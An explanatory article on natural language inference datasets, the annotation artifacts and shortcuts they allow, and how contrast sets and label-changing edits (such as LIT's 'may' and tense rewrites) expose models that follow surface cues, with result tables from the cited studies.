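# Contrast sets for natural language inference: what edits that change the label reveal about shortcuts

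## What is natural language inference, and what shortcuts does its data allow?

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the premise bears on the truth of the hypothesis. The correct answer, called the label, is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if neither is the case. Researchers have used the task since the mid-2000s to test whether programs understand language, because a model that did it well would have to handle word meaning, negation, quantity, tense and belief. They later added contrast sets, each made up of a test item and a few slightly edited versions of it, to check that a model's answer changes when the label does and otherwise stays the same. They wanted this check because of how people wrote the main NLI datasets.

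Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, but the premise doesn't specify the dogs' age or why they are running, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. This last label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Without it, both could be true, because the pets on the couch could be different animals from the dogs in the field.

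### How crowd workers wrote the data

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used this example to instruct the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI. They recruited about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones the hypotheses, which gave 570,152 pairs with the labels in almost equal shares. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and an individual label matched the majority 89% of the time. Models now score about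 as high as that 89%.

Photo captions describe what is visible, and seldom what somebody believes or what happened yesterday. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore collected a second corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* describes its 433,000 pairs, whose premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents. As with the first corpus, workers, 387 in all, read lines of text and wrote, for each line, a sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The "matched" test set covers the five genres that also occur in the training data, and the "mismatched" set covers the five that don't.

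Although both teams made sure that no premise in the test data also occurs in the training data, the two parts are not independent. Williams and colleagues picked their test items at random within each genre, so these items come from the same pool of workers as the training items, who had the same kind of instructions and the same temptation to finish quickly. If workers who need a false sentence tend to write that somebody is asleep, that tendency appears in both parts in roughly the same proportion. A model that learns it then gets higher in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on test items from the same source as the training items. Researchers call such an incidental link between words and labels, created by the way people wrote the dataset, an annotation artifact. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that collecting more pairs by the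 same procedure does not remove it.

In MNLI, the habits that matter are probably ones that the workers share rather than the quirks of individual writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this with BERT, a widely used language model. When they added a code for the writer to each MNLI pair, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5%, so writers do differ in ways that help to predict labels. But when they tested BERT on workers whose pairs it had not seen in training, accuracy rose for some groups and fell for others, by less than five points either way. Adding some of those workers' pairs to the training data hardly changed this.

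An artifact is a property of the data, and a shortcut is a rule that exploits it to predict the label from surface cues. A model that follows such a rule can do well on the dataset without doing the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds that the rule fails once the test conditions change. In NLI, the best-documented shortcuts use either the words of the hypothesis alone or the words it shares with the premise.

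### Words in the hypothesis that give the label away

Whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" is an entailment or a contradiction depends on the premise. A hypothesis-only model, which is a classifier that never sees the premise, should therefore do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time.

Two groups trained such classifiers in 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues adapted InferSent, a neural network that was then competitive on SNLI. The table gives their results in percent, next to those of DIIN, the best of three full models that Gururangan and colleagues retrained. The InferSent figures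 for MNLI are for the development data because the test labels were not public.

| Data | Always the commonest label | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only | DIIN, both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 86.5 |
| MNLI matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 77.0 |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 |

fastText saw only the hypotheses, yet it labeled two thirds of SNLI correctly. On MNLI, it scored only 1.6 points lower on the mismatched items, which come from genres absent from the training data, than on the matched ones. The cues evidently come much more from the writing procedure than from the subject matter.

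Poliak and colleagues tested their model on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where workers wrote the hypotheses themselves. Not every gain points to an artifact, though. In one dataset, the hypotheses assert that somebody or something was sentient, and the model could get answers right by having learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. That is knowledge about the world, even if it has nothing to do with the premise.

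To find the words responsible in SNLI and MNLI, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they had no connection:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

A value of zero means no link, and a higher value means the word reveals more about the label. The lists suggest that the workers wrote quickly. To contradict a description of a busy photograph, a worker can write that nobody is there or that everyone is sleeping, and "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" are strong signs of contradiction. So is "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. To write a true sentence, a worker can safely say less than the premise does. Dogs become "animals", guitars become "instruments" and beaches become "outdoors", and all three general words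 point to entailment. For a neutral sentence, workers add a detail that the premise cannot settle, which explains "tall", "sad" and "because". These additions also make neutral hypotheses longer, and about half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since the worked example about the two dogs contains both "animals" and "outdoors", and its neutral sentence includes a purpose.

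Some of these links are close to perfect. Poliak and colleagues used a plainer measure, the share of hypotheses with a given word that carry a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

If a word were unrelated to the label, about 0.33 of the examples containing it would have any given label. The share was 0.88 for "sleeping" and contradiction, 0.93 for "tall" and neutral, and 1.00 for "Nobody" and contradiction. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) found similar patterns for word pairs in the SNLI training data. "Nobody is" appeared 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, while "are outdoors" appeared with entailment in 89% of cases and "a sad" with neutral in 93%.

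Still, no single word explains a score of 67%. None of the five words most strongly linked to contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. The classifier gets its score by adding up many cues, most of them rare, so deleting the ten most predictive words would not clean the dataset.

To test whether models that see both sentences also use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues sorted the test items into "easy" ones, which fastText had got right from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. DIIN scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap has persisted in models since 2018. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) drew just under 300 hypotheses from each group and tested RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, after training it on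 NLI data. It scored 98.9% on the easy sample and 83.1% on the hard one.

This gap is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it looks. The score of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that Ignatev and colleagues did not train on SNLI, also fell, from 96.3% to 85.6%. Some hard items may be harder for other reasons, or have more doubtful labels. In a more direct test, Ignatev and colleagues replaced every premise with "Something is happening" and counted how often the models still gave the original label. Neutral is usually the correct answer with this premise, and a model that always gave it would match the original label about a third of the time. RoBERTa matched it for 51.4% of the easy hypotheses and 28.1% of the hard ones. Its answers therefore follow the give-away words when the premise is uninformative, but the experiment doesn't show how much they do so with an ordinary premise.

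### Words that the two sentences share

A hypothesis-only model cannot detect shortcuts that need the premise, such as labeling a hypothesis as entailed when all its words appear in the premise. The quickest way to write a true hypothesis is to copy the premise and delete something. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Because the labels are equally common, a hypothesis made up only of premise words is an entailment about 96% of the time.

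A model can learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. This rule ignores word order, so it fails on pairs like those in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge," but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it contains the same words. McCoy and colleagues built a test for this rule and showed that models trained on MNLI tend to answer "entailment" in both cases.

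The training data do little to discourage this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set that fit the rule and 261 that break it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model can handle these pairs by learning a second surface rule, that dropping a "not" means contradiction, while keeping the first.

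The 261 exceptions are also less than 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs. If the proportion is the same in the test data, a test set of 10,000 items would contain about seven. Getting all seven wrong would lower a model's accuracy by only about 0.07 percentage points, too little to notice.

Removing the items whose hypotheses give away the label doesn't help either. Ignatev and colleagues ranked hypotheses by a crude measure of how much wording they shared with the premise, and this ranking predicted the right label more often on the hard SNLI items (44.6%) than on the easy ones (39.1%). They also wrote 200 pairs with premises like "The girl who greets the dog laughs" and hypotheses like "The girl laughs" or "The dog laughs". RoBERTa labelled 65.5% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

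### What a score near 90% leaves open

Good models trained on SNLI or MNLI now answer about nine in ten test items correctly. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports that RoBERTa scores 91% on SNLI, and 70% when trained on the hypotheses alone. The best MNLI scores in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) are 91.3% with both sentences and 61.7% without the premise.

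A high hypothesis-only score shows that a full model could get that far while ignoring the premise, but not whether it does. Srikanth and Rudinger argue this, I think rightly, on the grounds that the hypothesis-only classifier is a different model. They compare it to a person who learns a task from examples with the relevant context cut out. That person has to rely on whatever cues remain, but might have learned to do the task properly from the complete examples. Elazar and colleagues agree that the score measures the dataset. By contrast, Román Jaimes, whose small model scored 61.6% on SNLI without the premise and 89.4% with it, comes close to saying that the first 60 or 70 points are guesswork and only the rest is inference.

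RoBERTa scores 21 points higher on SNLI with the premise than without it. This shows that RoBERTa uses the premise, but it doesn't show how. The model could, for example, be counting the words that the premise and hypothesis share.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it would have done so whether it had learned the shapes, the positions or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No number of additional pictures from that source could have shown which it had learned. When the stars and moons appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned the positions.

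A model could score 91% on SNLI by working out what the two sentences say about each other. It could also get that score by answering "contradiction" when somebody in the hypothesis is asleep and "entailment" when the words match, and working out the meaning only when neither cue is present. The standard test cannot distinguish between these models because the cue and the meaning lead to the same label on nearly all of its items.

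## What is a contrast set, and how is a model scored on one?

To tell whether a model understands the text or only follows a cue, a tester needs items on which the cue and the meaning lead to different labels. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a dataset's makers write such items themselves. They take items from the test set and edit each one slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. A model passes a contrast set only if it labels the original and all its edits correctly.

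### Filling the gaps around a test item

Gardner and colleagues explain the idea with a drawing in which every possible item is a point, colored by its label. The decision boundary, where the colors meet, winds back and forth, and a model that has learned the task follows it. But the people who write a dataset have habits that leave some regions of the drawing empty, and a straight line may be enough to separate the points that remain. A model that has learned only the straight line still does well on the test, because the test points leave the same regions empty.

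SNLI, for example, has hardly any entailments about cats or sleeping, although they would be easy to write. Nobody can fill all such gaps, because there are too many possible sentences. A contrast set fills only the area around one test item. If the true boundary between labels runs close by, a few small edits will cross it, and a model that has the boundary in the wrong place will mislabel some of the edited examples. Small edits also keep most of the original's cues, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to repeat its old answer when the correct label has changed.

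In symbols, let x be an item (for NLI, a premise with its hypothesis), y its correct label, and d(x, x′) a measure of how far apart two items are. The local decision boundary around x consists of all items within a small distance ε of x, together with their correct labels:

B(x) = { (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε }

"Boundary" may seem an odd word for a collection of labeled items. But sentences don't form a continuous space in which one could draw a line, and anyone who knows the labels of all the items near x also knows where they change. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from B(x). A model f passes it if

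f(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

and the model's contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets that it passes. The original is one of the items it has to get right.

These formulas don't specify how to measure the distance between two sentences or which nearby items to pick. Gardner and colleagues leave both choices to experts, who first list the abilities the dataset should test and then write edits that test them. The definition also doesn't require the label to change. One of their originals, about the order of two events, reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." Moving the "once" clause to the front keeps the order of events the same, while replacing "once" with "before" reverses it.

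### One set, scored by hand

An NLI contrast set can be as small as the four pairs below. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) took the original pair from SNLI and asked crowd workers to edit it for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. The three edits shown here are instead made up for illustration. All four pairs have the same hypothesis, "The man has no glasses."

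| Premise | Label | Model that reads both sentences | Model that ignores the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. (original) | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| An older man without glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | entailment | entailment | contradiction |
| An older man raises his eyebrows in surprise. | neutral | neutral | contradiction |
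| An elderly man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |

The model in the last column has learned that "no" in a hypothesis signals contradiction. The original pair alone can't distinguish it from the model that reads both sentences. Its accuracy on all four pairs is 50%, better than guessing, but it fails the set. It would fail whichever label it gave, because the correct label for the same hypothesis changes within the set.

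The same model would have passed if the set had contained only the original and the "elderly" edit, which preserves the label. When every edit in a set changes only the premise and preserves the label, a model that ignores the premise has a consistency equal to its accuracy on the originals. For the hypothesis-only version of InferSent, that would be about 69% on SNLI.

It also matters which sentence the editor changes. The crowd workers rewrote the hypothesis of this pair as "The man wears glasses" (entailment) and "The man wears bifocals" (neutral). Both edits remove the "no" along with the contradiction, so a model that relies on negation would correctly stop predicting contradiction, and with a second rule about shared words it might even predict the new label. Editing the premise tests a cue in the hypothesis more strictly because the cue stays in place. To test a shortcut based on shared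 words, the editor should keep the words and change their order, as in the pair about the actor who paid the judge.

### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, usually with help from the datasets' creators. For each dataset, they took a model at or near the state of the art, trained it on the original training data and tested it on the original items and on the edits. The scores are percentages, but not all of them measure accuracy. Those for DROP and Quoref, for example, are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. "Edits" and "Sets" are counts.

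| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Edits | Sets | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 994 | 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | whether a film review is positive | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | which of two events came first | 401 | 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | which word a prepositional phrase belongs to | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
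| PERSPECTRUM | whether an argument is for or against a claim | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | questions that need counting or arithmetic | 947 | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | 700 | 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | how a cause and effect apply to a new situation | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 339 | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
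| MC-TACO | how long, how often or when things plausibly happen | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every model scored lower on the edited examples, by 4.6 points (PERSPECTRUM) to 25.7 points (DROP). Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing the rows, which differ in model, size and kind of edit. Comparing kinds of edit within a dataset is safer and can show where a model is weak. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 when the edit added a reasoning step to the question, but 47.3 when it changed the order of events.

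None of the ten datasets is SNLI or MNLI. Four years later, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, still knew of no contrast set for SNLI written by experts. The closest of the ten to NLI are BoolQ and PERSPECTRUM, where the model also judges one text in light of another. One BoolQ passage describes the White House as the home of every US president since John Adams. The original question is whether the president lives there, and the edited one is whether George Washington did. In PERSPECTRUM, an argument for living in space supports the original claim but opposes the edited one, which is that people should drop that ambition. The model for BoolQ lost 15.0 points and the one for PERSPECTRUM lost 4.6, a gap wide enough that these results give only a rough idea of what to expect for NLI. The PERSPECTRUM edits are also all of one type,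 a negation of the claim, and the drop amounts to about ten more errors on 217 items.

The edited items might be harder than the originals or have more wrong labels. To check this, team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and one edit of each for four of the datasets, not including BoolQ. They scored 0.4 points lower on the edits for IMDb (the models dropped 9.6), 1.2 for PERSPECTRUM (models 4.6), 3.0 for ROPES (models 15.2) and 6.8 for Quoref (models 15.1). Some of the models' drop on Quoref may therefore come from harder or mislabeled items, though with samples as small as 100, a difference of a few points could also be chance.

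### What independent errors do to consistency

The consistency figures look far worse than the accuracies. Much of that is arithmetic. Suppose a model gets a share a of the originals and a share b of the edits right, and that an error on one item makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. With k edits in each set, the model passes

a × b^k

of the sets. If it is right 90% of the time on every kind of item, its consistency is 81% with one edit per set, 66% with three and 53% with five. This model has no shortcut at all, only a 10% error rate. A consistency below accuracy is therefore not in itself a sign of shortcuts, and the figure to compare it with is the product.

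For PERSPECTRUM, which has one edit per set, the product is 0.903 × 0.857, or 77.4%. The observed consistency is slightly higher, at 78.8%, so it gives no reason for suspicion beyond the 4.6-point drop in accuracy. In the parsing data (UD English), the product is 29.8% and the observed consistency is 17.3%. An edit in this dataset changes, for example, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", so that the final phrase modifies "demanded" instead of "talks".

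The three parsing figures can also be used to work out how often the parser gave the same answer for both sentences. It was right on both in 17.3% of the sets, on exactly one in 64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3 = 76.1%, and on neither in the remaining 6.6%. There are only two reasonable attachments and the edit switches the correct one, so being right on exactly one sentence means giving the same answer twice. If the parser's errors on the two sentences were independent, this would have happened in about half of the sets instead of three quarters. Its choice seems to depend on the words before the preposition and very little on those after it.

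High accuracies leave less room for such conclusions. With one edit per set, consistency can't be lower than a + b − 1 or higher than the smaller of a and b. For IMDb the minimum is 78.0% and the product 79.0%, so a model whose errors never coincided would be almost impossible to tell from one whose errors were independent. (The reported 77.8% is marginally below the minimum, perhaps because the original accuracy comes from slightly different items.)

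The number of edits per set can mislead in the same way. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) tested a RoBERTa model on an NLI contrast set in which every edit changes the label. The model scored 91.6% on the originals, 72.3% on the edits and 56.4% on consistency. If each original had one edit, consistency could not be below 63.9%, so many originals presumably had more. With an average of one and a half edits per original and independent errors, consistency would be about 56%.

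On BoolQ, by contrast, consistency was above the product. BoolQ has almost five edits per set, and if all sets were that size, independent errors would give a consistency of about 17%. The model reached 59%. Unless the sets vary enormously in size, its errors must have clustered in some of them. This happens when some passages are harder than others, and it raises consistency whether or not the model uses shortcuts, so a consistency above the product doesn't prove that a model avoids them.

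When each item has many edits, even a good model will fail most sets. A model that is 95% accurate on each edit would pass only 36% of sets with 20 edits, assuming its errors are independent. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) has at least 20 edits for every item and uses a softer rule, counting an item as correct if the model gets a chosen share of its edits right. The paper reports results for a range of shares.

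Some researchers define "consistency" differently. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) defines it as the probability that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. By this measure, a model with 90% accuracy on every problem would score 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and one that was always right on nine problems in ten and always wrong on the tenth would score 100%. Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, define consistency as giving the same answer before and after the edit, right or wrong, so a model unaffected by the edits would be perfectly consistent.

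### How contrast sets differ from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is also a slightly edited item, but it is made to fool a particular model. The attacker starts from a pair that the model labels correctly and looks for an edit that changes the model's answer but not the correct label. For example, the attacker might swap "field" for "meadow" and "dogs" for "hounds" until the model no longer labels the hypothesis that there are animals outdoors as entailed. Success shows that the model is too sensitive to something irrelevant. The same model can also keep its answer when something relevant has changed, and label-changing edits test for this opposite fault.

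Gardner and colleagues also want editors to write without seeing any model's answers. Keeping only the edits that fool a model shows that it can fail, but not how often it fails on edits that weren't selected to fool it. Those edits also target one model's weaknesses, so using them to compare it with other models may be unfair to it. Gardner and colleagues do allow editors to try a model on a few early edits to find out which phenomena are worth their time.

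### Who should write the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write the edits, ideally the people who made the dataset, because they know best what it should test. For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, partly because few sentences allowed the change. Contrast sets therefore stay small, and they contain only the phenomena their writers thought of. For a dataset as old as SNLI, experts would also know how existing models fail, and that knowledge could influence their edits even if they didn't use a model while writing them. This is one reason Gardner and colleagues would like new datasets to come with contrast sets.

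Crowd workers can produce more edits. Those who edited SNLI for Kaushik and colleagues took about four minutes and earned $0.65 per edit, and other workers checked the labels. But crowd workers' habits created the artifacts in the first place, and edits can have artifacts too. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the SNLI editors tended to create contradictions with simple tricks such as negation. Wu and colleagues add that people overlook whole types of edit. When asked to reverse "It is great for kids," they may think of "not great" and miss "great for no one."

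The labels can also be unreliable. When Chen and colleagues had new annotators label a sample of the crowdworkers' SNLI edits, the majority chose the intended label for 82.6% and the original pair's label for about 12%. A model that also chose the original label for one of those 12% would be marked wrong, even though it agreed with most of the new annotators.

Grammar rules take almost no work per edit and make the same change every time. Li and colleagues use them to change tense or insert "may", and also infer the new label by rule. However, the rules could handle only about a fifth of the pairs in SNLI and MNLI, and experts agreed with just 76% of the labels inferred for label-changing edits.

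Language models can write more varied edits than rules can, and do so quickly. Their weak point is again the label. Gardner and colleagues objected in 2020 that a program able to push an item across the boundary would in most cases already have to be able to do the task. There have been three ways around this:

- Wu and colleagues let a fine-tuned GPT-2 write the edits and paid crowd workers to label them. They estimate that this takes about 70% less effort than writing edits by hand. Because other labels proved hard to flip, they took more of their originals from entailments, and a set with that bias is especially hard on models that answer "entailment" too readily.
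- Chen and colleagues had GPT-3 write the edits, mainly for use as training data, and kept those that moved another NLI model toward the intended label. Annotators confirmed that label for 83.1% of them, about the same share as for the crowd's edits. As a test, however, such a collection would have a model in the loop, and it would probably be too easy for models that resemble the filter.
- Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked only for edits that preserve the label, since they had no annotators to verify that a label had changed. Such a set can't expose a model that ignores the edited words.

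Without human labels, the score may also depend heavily on who or what writes the edits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had seven language models edit SNLI items and tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on them. It scored 86.3% on the originals, 80.6% on the edits by GPT-4o and 48.6% on those by Llama 2 13B, a small open model. Llama's edits may have been harder, or they may have changed labels by accident. They also altered about twice as much of the text.

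Having another model check the labels doesn't solve this yet. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judges on label-changing SNLI edits by five language models. In every sample, people found that all the edits had changed the label, while the model judges put the share 14 to 62 percentage points lower. The human figure looks too high, since Chen and colleagues' annotators saw no change of label in about 7% of GPT-3's edits, but 7% is far too small to explain the gap. Newer models may be better judges, but anyone relying on them would first have to compare them with people.

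Label-preserving edits are easier to automate. Zgreabăn and colleagues replace a word that occurs in both sentences, such as "girl", with another to which at least one of several language models assigns at least as high a probability in that position. A replacement can still change the label if it already occurs in the pair. For example, if "two poodles and a boy swim", then "only one boy swims" is true, but replacing "boy" with "poodle" in both sentences makes the second false. They therefore exclude such replacements. One of them checked 300 of the remaining edits, and all preserved the inference.

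For label-changing edits to NLI pairs, Wu and colleagues' approach of having a program write the edits and people label them seems the best of these options. It saves people the time of writing and still has them assign the labels, the step where programs are least reliable.

### What a pass is worth

Even a carefully built contrast set can only show that a model fails, a limit Gardner and colleagues call "solely negative predictive power". Nobody can label every sentence close to the original, so a model may pass the set and still have the boundary in the wrong place between the items. A model that gets all four pairs about the man's glasses right might have learned only that "without" in the premise goes with "no" in the hypothesis. It would then fail on a premise in which the man has left his glasses at home, which is just as close to the original but isn't in the set. Consistency on a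 contrast set is therefore an upper bound on how well a model handles the neighborhood of a test item, and adding edits to the set can only lower that bound or leave it unchanged.

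## How much more do models lose when an edit changes the label?

A model may get an edited pair wrong because it missed a change in the label or because it has trouble with any rewritten sentence. Edits that preserve the label help to separate these explanations, because a model that had trouble with rewritten sentences in general would lose accuracy on them too. In 2020, Li and colleagues made this comparison with LIT, their program for editing sentences by grammar rules. On MNLI, RoBERTa-large lost 4 to 7 percentage points of accuracy when an edit preserved the label and 50 to 88 points when it changed it.

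### How LIT rewrites a sentence

LIT doesn't edit the words of a sentence directly. It works out a representation of the meaning, changes that, and turns the result back into English. For both conversions it uses the English Resource Grammar, a set of rules that took linguists more than twenty years to write and that covers about 83% of the sentences in a standard collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. With the sentence "Alice saw Bob", the program goes through four steps:

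1. A parser applies the grammar and produces a list of small statements about the meaning. There is one for each name and one for the seeing, with slots for who saw and who was seen, and a note that the event lies in the past. The list also records which statement is the main one.
2. A rule changes the list. To put the emphasis on Alice, it adds a statement for the "is" of "it is", fills its slots with Alice and the seeing, and makes it the main one.
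3. The grammar, run in reverse, produces sentences that express the new meaning, such as "It is Alice who saw Bob." Linguists call this construction an it-cleft. If a rule asks for something that English doesn't allow, such as "Alice may will see Bob," no sentence comes out.
4. Several wordings often fit the same meaning. LIT keeps the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2, which means the one that this language model finds least surprising.

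Other rules change the tense, insert "may", negate the sentence, turn it into a question, make it passive, or swap its subject and object. Rules can also be combined, as when "The boy is making snowballs" becomes "It is the boy who will be making snowballs."

The grammar rejects most ungrammatical sentences but lets odd ones through, such as "A bike is being ridden by no woman." To check how common bad output was, Li and colleagues had three graduate students judge 50 sentences for each of eleven edits or combinations of edits. By majority vote, the students accepted every sentence with "may", every future-tense sentence and 96% of the past-tense ones. Acceptance was lowest, at 82%, for sentences that were both past tense and passive. Bad grammar is therefore a poor explanation for why models do worst on "may" and on the tenses in the results below.

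### Which label each edit should produce

LIT produces sentences without labels, so Li and colleagues added the labels with simple rules. They tested models only on edits involving clefts, passives, "may" and tense. The table applies these edits to their own example, a contradiction. The last row follows the same pattern as the one above it.

| Edit | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
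| none | Alice is driving a car. | Alice is playing piano. | contradiction |
| it-cleft | It is Alice who is driving a car. | It is Alice who is playing piano. | contradiction |
| passive | A car is being driven by Alice. | Piano is being played by Alice. | contradiction |
| "may" in the premise | Alice may be driving a car. | Alice is playing piano. | neutral |
| future premise, past hypothesis | Alice will be driving a car. | Alice was playing piano. | neutral |
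| past premise, future hypothesis | Alice was driving a car. | Alice will be playing piano. | neutral |

Clefts and passives change the emphasis but not the facts, so the label stays the same. Adding "may" to the premise makes its claim only a possibility, so contradictions and entailments become neutral. If Alice may be driving, she could be at the piano instead, and "Two dogs may be running through a field" doesn't guarantee that there are animals outdoors. The tense edits move the two sentences to different times. These pairs are also labeled neutral, because what Alice will do tomorrow seldom settles what she did yesterday. This rule gets some labels wrong. For example, if Alice died, she will not be eating later, so that pair is still a contradiction.

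The "may" edit leaves the hypothesis, and any cue in it, unchanged. The tense edits change both sentences but keep nearly all the content words, so they preserve most of the overlap between premise and hypothesis.

An originally neutral pair would stay neutral under all of these rules. Li and colleagues don't say whether they kept such pairs in the label-changing sets, but the scores imply that they left out all or nearly all of them. If a third of the originals had been neutral, a model that ignored the edits would have got close to a third of the edited pairs right, but some scores are far lower.

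### Losses on MNLI

The models were trained on the ordinary MNLI training data, without any edited pairs, and Li and colleagues tested them on the development data. The table shows percent accuracy on matched pairs for the largest and smallest models. A plus sign marks a combined edit, such as a tense mismatch in which both sentences are also clefts.

| Edit | Pairs | RoBERTa-large, originals | RoBERTa-large, edited | BERT-base, originals | BERT-base, edited |
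|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it-cleft | about 1,000 | 91.86 | 85.17 | 88.36 | 83.21 |
| passive | 236 | 95.28 | 90.99 | 89.27 | 85.41 |
| "may" in the premise | about 1,000 | 90.90 | 15.13 | 88.72 | 13.75 |
| future premise, past hypothesis | 221 | 93.21 | 5.43 | 89.14 | 7.69 |
| future/past + it-cleft | 259 | 94.21 | 6.18 | 91.89 | 8.49 |
| future/past + passive | 59 | 94.92 | 6.78 | 91.53 | 6.78 |
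| past premise, future hypothesis | 262 | 91.60 | 41.98 | 87.02 | 41.98 |
| past/future + it-cleft | 288 | 90.97 | 34.38 | 86.81 | 37.50 |
| past/future + passive | 61 | 93.44 | 32.79 | 88.52 | 31.15 |

The correct label after every label-changing edit is "neutral". Random guessing would get a third of the edited pairs right, but RoBERTa-large scored only 15% with "may" and 5% with a future premise and past hypothesis. Scores this far below chance mean that it tended to answer "entailment" or "contradiction". A model that ignored the edits would score 0% on the label-changing pairs that it had originally labeled correctly, and would lose nothing on clefts and passives. RoBERTa-large comes close to that, except where the hypothesis is in the future tense.

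The model lost 6.7 points on clefts and 4.3 on passives. These edits don't change the label, so the losses give a rough idea of how much unusual wording alone lowers the score. Even if wording had twice that effect on the "may" and tense edits, it would leave most of the loss on them unexplained.

A larger model helped only with the label-preserving edits. RoBERTa-large scored 5.6 points higher than BERT-base on passives, but only 1.4 points higher on "may", and it was level or slightly behind on the tense mismatches. BERT-large scored between the two on clefts (84.35%) and passives (87.12%), and about the same as BERT-base on the label-changing edits (13.75% for "may", 8.60% for a future premise and 41.22% for a past one).

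The gap is at least as wide in other data. On the mismatched MNLI pairs, RoBERTa-large scored 85.9% on clefts, 89.4% on passives and 12.4% with "may". After training on SNLI, its score fell only 2 to 3 points on clefts and passives, but fell from 95.9% to 5.4% with "may".

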